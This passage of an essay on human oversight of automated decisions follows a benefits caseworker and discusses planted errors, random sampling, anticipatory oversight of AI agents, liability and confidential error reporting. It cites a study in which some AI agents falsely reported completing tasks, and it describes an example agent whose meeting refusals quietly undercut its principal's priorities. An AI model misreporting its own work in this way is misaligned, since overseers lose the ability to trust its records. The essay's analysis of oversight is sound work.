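Checking all 200 of Ruth's letters for ten minutes each would take more than four people. That might cost more than the software saves. If so, the agency can afford the software only because it doesn't pay for proper checks. A time limit also doesn't help a reviewer who has nothing to check the letters against.

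### Access to the case and freedom to override

Putting the payslips beside the draft would be much cheaper. The best evidence for this is from Allegheny County, where call screeners could look up a family's records and were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. But this evidence comes from only one county, and a reviewer with no time may not look at documents even when they are on her screen.

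The agency could let Ruth override without penalty by no longer counting rejected letters against her quota and by asking her to explain some of her approvals as well as her overrides. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Workers in several studies described pressure to agree, but those accounts don't show how well they would use more freedom. Green cites substantial evidence that people tend to override algorithms in harmful rather than beneficial ways. American judges, for example, have often overridden risk scores in punitive and racially biased ways.

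He is also sceptical of policies that treat frequent overrides as a sign of real oversight. If a tool needs many overrides, he argues, the agency should improve it or stop using it. A target for overrides would also be easy to cheat, since Ruth could reject five letters a day without opening a file.

### Planted errors

Airports test whether baggage screeners are paying attention. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, records whether the screener notices, and then displays a notice that the weapon was not real.

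This also makes targets less rare, which helps because people often miss things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search images of simulated luggage for tools. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe's group later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback reduced later misses. It is less certain whether this works for letters.

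Suppose the agency plants 20 wrong letters among Ruth's 1,000 each week and removes them before they go out. If she catches 12, her measured detection rate is 60 percent, but with so few letters her true rate could plausibly be from about 38 to 82 percent. After ten weeks at the same rate, the range would narrow to about 53 to 67 percent. The agency could therefore learn something about its review process long before it had fair grounds to discipline Ruth for a bad week.

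Low scores may be weak evidence about the individual. Most people in Anthropic's test of command approvals let the planted dangerous command through, and when so many people fail, replacing them is unlikely to help.

The main weakness of planted errors is that somebody has to think of them. If nobody at the agency knows that the software can count a payslip twice, nobody will plant a letter with that mistake, and Ruth could score 90 percent on the planted letters while missing every real case of a payslip counted twice.

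### Checking some letters properly

A thorough review of randomly chosen letters can find faults that nobody has thought of. At ten minutes each, Ruth could fully check 48 letters in eight hours if she skipped the other 152. In the earlier invented figures, duplicate payslips spoil 20 letters in every 1,000. She would then have about a 62 percent chance of checking at least one of the spoiled letters on any day, and a better than 99 percent chance over a five-day week. Once she found one, the agency could fix the software for everybody.

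The United States has checked food-stamp decisions by random sampling for decades. Each month, states draw a sample of cases and investigate them in full, and federal reviewers recheck some of them. In the 2024 fiscal year, they found that about 11 percent of the money was paid in the wrong amounts, counting overpayments and underpayments. States whose error rates stay high can owe the federal government money. The penalty falls on the state, which decides how many caseworkers to hire, rather than on the caseworker.

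It also gives states a reason to find fewer errors. Federal officials found so many problems with the states' data that they published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016. Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million in 2017 to settle claims that they had improperly lowered their reported rates. When an agency samples its own decisions, someone outside the agency needs to check the sample.

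Sampling would also do little for the man who lost his flat. There would be a 76 percent chance that Ruth never saw his letter. The agency could defend sampling if it prevented more wrong refusals overall, but it couldn't honestly put her name on letters she hadn't read.

### Setting the rules before an agent acts

Giving reviewers more time for each decision isn't practical when an AI agent makes dozens of decisions an hour. Baum and colleagues propose "anticipatory oversight", in which a person sets the terms on which the agent may act, then studies what it did and revises those terms.

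Their example is a secretary agent that sorts messages, drafts routine replies, and schedules or declines meetings for the head of a research group. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a slot already being taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals go to them. By Friday the agent has undermined her commitment to supervising students without making one obviously bad decision. She could easily have approved every refusal herself without noticing the pattern.

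She therefore writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It covers the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision to her. She might rank students' requests for supervision above journalists' requests for comment, and require the agent to ask her before turning down the same student a second time. Afterwards she looks through the agent's records for patterns and rewrites the agenda. She may not realise how much she cares about short-notice requests until she sees how many the agent refused.

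Baum and colleagues identify four points where this can fail and say who would be answerable for each. The cases in the middle column extend their example.

| Failure | What could happen | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | She never writes down that students take priority | The head of the group |
| Translation | She writes it down, but the system reduces it to a crude rule, such as accepting students only on Tuesdays | The provider of the agent |
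| Compliance | The system represents her instruction correctly, but the agent turns students away anyway | The provider of the agent |
| Inspection | Nobody notices the pattern of refusals | The head of the group if she didn't look, or the provider if the records were unreadable |

In Ruth's office, someone who can change how the software works, probably her manager, should write the agenda. The agenda could require the software to hold any claim with two payslips of the same date and amount, and to send Ruth both payslips with a warning. She would then get the suspicious case by itself instead of having to find it among 200. But the manager would first have to know that duplicates were a problem, perhaps from a sample Ruth had checked.

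### Whether this is only an illusion of control

Baum and colleagues themselves raise the objection that agendas and inspection records could make it look as if somebody is in control when nobody is. The head of the group could copy a standard agenda, tick a box each Friday and never change anything. Her agenda would then be much like the pseudo-choices in *Don't blame me*.

They reply that the illusion would at least be identifiable, because a list of rules without reasons differs from an agenda that explains its rules, and filing a record differs from reading it for patterns. They concede that this doesn't prevent oversight from becoming theatre. By their definition, changing a working agenda should change the agent's behaviour, so an auditor could test the agenda more directly by altering one instruction and checking whether the behaviour changes.

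An auditor would still need reliable records. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tried to make working agents fail, and some agents reported that they had completed tasks when they hadn't. An auditor who inspects only an agent's own account of its week's work is relying on evidence that an AI prepared, much as people do in AI-assisted evaluation.

A more serious problem is that moving control to an earlier stage could move the moral crumple zone there too. Inspecting and revising an agenda takes regular attention, and Baum and colleagues say that organisations must treat the time for it as non-negotiable. They also acknowledge that an employer's policies may dictate part of the agenda. If a junior manager has to sign an agenda that she mostly didn't write and has no time to inspect, she is in much the same position as Ruth. The proposal is philosophical and hasn't been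 tested, so there is no evidence yet of how often this would happen.

### Making the agency prove its case first

Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. According to Green, the three companies behind the system immediately blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they put such a system into use.

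Green's remedy, institutional oversight, would require leaders like the chief to defend that choice in advance. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish a written case for it. Green would prohibit some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the tool was. For other uses, the agency would have to show how much individual discretion the decision calls for and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

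Green would let an algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, Green would have people decide without it. Green would also have people decide alone in the mixed cases, unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants a human to oversee the algorithm would have to show that people can do it. He suggests testing the arrangement first with laypeople, because that is quick and cheap, then with practitioners in a laboratory, and monitoring it after adoption. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. His model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

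For Ruth's agency, the result would depend heavily on the test conditions. If caseworkers caught 80 percent of the errors in a laboratory where they had ten minutes a letter, that would be very weak evidence of how many they would catch in an office with a quota of 200. The approval should therefore cover the quota as well as the software, so a manager who raised the quota would need a new test.

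Of the remedies discussed so far, this one does the most to address the decisions that caused Ruth's problem. It is also largely untried, since none of the 41 policies that Green surveyed required anyone to test how well people oversee an algorithm before putting it into use. Agencies would write the case for their own plans, and a town council may not know enough to challenge it. Green thinks operators' accountability should depend on whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to do the job, though he doesn't want to give them complete immunity.

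### Making those in control pay

Existing law often makes employers pay, but lawmakers could remove the need to prove that anyone was careless. American states began doing something similar for workplace injuries in the 1910s, with workers' compensation laws that made employers pay no matter who was at fault.

James Chelius (1976) found that deaths from machinery fell after the change, but Price Fishback (1987) found that deaths in coal mines rose. This is probably because miners worked largely unsupervised and controlled many of the dangers themselves, whereas a factory owner could put a guard on a machine. If so, making the employer pay improves safety mainly when the employer controls the danger. Ruth's agency is more like the factory, because it chose both the software and the quota.

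On the earlier figures, 24 wrong verdicts a week get past Ruth. If all of them were refusals and each cost the agency £500, it would pay £12,000 a week and would soon find the money for more reviewers or better software. But according to the nH Predict complaint, only 0.2 percent of patients appealed. If the same share of claimants asked for compensation, the agency would pay an average of £24 a week, too little to change anything. Food-stamp penalties avoid this problem because they depend on the errors in a random sample, whether or not anyone complains.

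Both the agency and the vendor should be held responsible, because the vendor is better placed to prevent a payslip fault and the agency is better placed to lower the quota. A contract in which the agency promises to cover the vendor's losses could undo the division of responsibility the law intended.

### Letting the software decide openly

The agency could remove Ruth's approval step, so that nobody signs for a review that didn't happen. Its letters would state that software made the decision, list the payslips it counted, and explain how to get a person to look at the claim.

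Few organisations let AI act without prior human approval. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese report based on Bloomberg's coverage, describes a Wharton School study from October 2026. In that study, 48 percent of managers said they let AI do the work but had a person approve the result before it took effect. Only 17 percent said they let AI act by itself, with monitoring or sample checks.

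Labeling Michigan's automated fraud findings as automated would have protected caseworkers from blance, but it wouldn't have helped the people the software wrongly accused. Removing the approver makes sense only if the software is accurate enough by Green's standard and people can easily get mistakes corrected. Even then, claimants who don't understand the letter or are too ill to reply would lose out.

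### Reporting mistakes without punishment

None of these remedies works well if people hide what goes wrong. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood when they could safely descend, and their airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the pilots at TWA.

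The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who broke a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the regulator may still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

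There is good evidence that protection of this kind makes people report more. After Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting in 2001, reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Mistakes are unlikely to have increased that much, so controllers had presumably left most of their mistakes unreported before the change.

It is much harder to show that the reports prevented accidents, because flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons, including better aircraft and training. Reports also achieve nothing unless somebody acts on them. Before the crash of Flight 447, Airbus, Air France and the regulators had all received reports of iced-up probes.

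A similar scheme could let Ruth say, "I approved about 150 letters today without opening the file," without risking her job. The report probably shouldn't go to her manager, who set the quota. An outside body could compare reports from several agencies and see that reviewers using the same software had the same problem. The man who lost his flat would still need compensation from someone. He might object to a promise not to punish anybody, but the promise needs to cover only honest mistakes by people like Ruth, not a manager who reads the reports and does nothing.

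### The case for a named person

These measures may seem to leave nobody responsible. If the software decides, the agency pays and Ruth's reports are confidential, there may be nobody who worries about the letters. A named person has a reason to take care, and the claimant knows whom to ask.

SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes advice given in September 2026 by a panel run by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group. The organisers asked 29 experts whether governance that treats AI agents as autonomous decision-makers will fail, and 72 percent said it will. The resulting article advised organisations to "Name a human accountable for every decision", on the grounds that courts, regulators and boards need somebody to hold responsible. It also advised them to "Govern the system, not the agent", and to share responsibility among the developers, the company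 that uses the agent and the people who decided what it should do.

SmarterArticles sees a tension between the two pieces of advice, because naming someone is much easier than building a working system of shared responsibility. Organisations are likely to do only the easy part. The experts' agreement doesn't resolve this, because they voted on whether to treat agents as decision-makers, not on whether naming people reduces errors.

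Some experiments suggest that accountability makes people more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that participants who had to account for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation-bias errors, but the earlier experiment with airline pilots had found no significant effect. The effect may also depend on what people are held accountable for. Ruth's manager sees every day whether she has met her quota, but may never find out whether her letters were right.

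*Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers described an AI as an employee, the managers identified 18 percent fewer errors and held individuals less accountable for them, by 9 percentage points. This fits the idea that people check less when they feel less responsible, but the managers may instead have trusted an "employee" more. The study also compared two descriptions of an AI, not offices with and without a named person.

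Naming someone in advance also forces an organisation to decide who answers for an AI's errors, which it may have avoided doing. Respondents in the Wharton study disagreed about who should answer for a chatbot's serious error. The employee who had deployed it, that employee's manager and the company's risk department each got about a quarter of the answers. Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that Jeremy Korst, who co-wrote the study, said senior leaders most often replied that they had never thought about it.

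There is a strong argument for naming a responsible person, but that person doesn't have to be Ruth. *Who should own AI?* (Smith, 2026), which draws on a survey of 2,891 European leaders, concludes that good governance depends less on naming an owner than on building accountability into decision rights and managers' authority. A survey of leaders can't prove this, but the conclusion fits the evidence from coal mines and factories.

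British banking regulation ties responsibility to control. Since 2016, banks have had to tell regulators which senior manager is responsible for each important part of the business, and regulators can penalise a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that part. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. Carlos Abarca, its chief information officer at the time, had the authority to demand proper checks on whether the bank's supplier was ready, and regulators fined him £81,620 for not making sure the bank had done them.

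An equivalent rule for the benefits agency would put the manager's name on the quota and an executive's name on the decision to buy the software. Ruth could still sign the letters she had really checked. For the others, the man's lawyer would find the name of someone who could have changed how the office worked.
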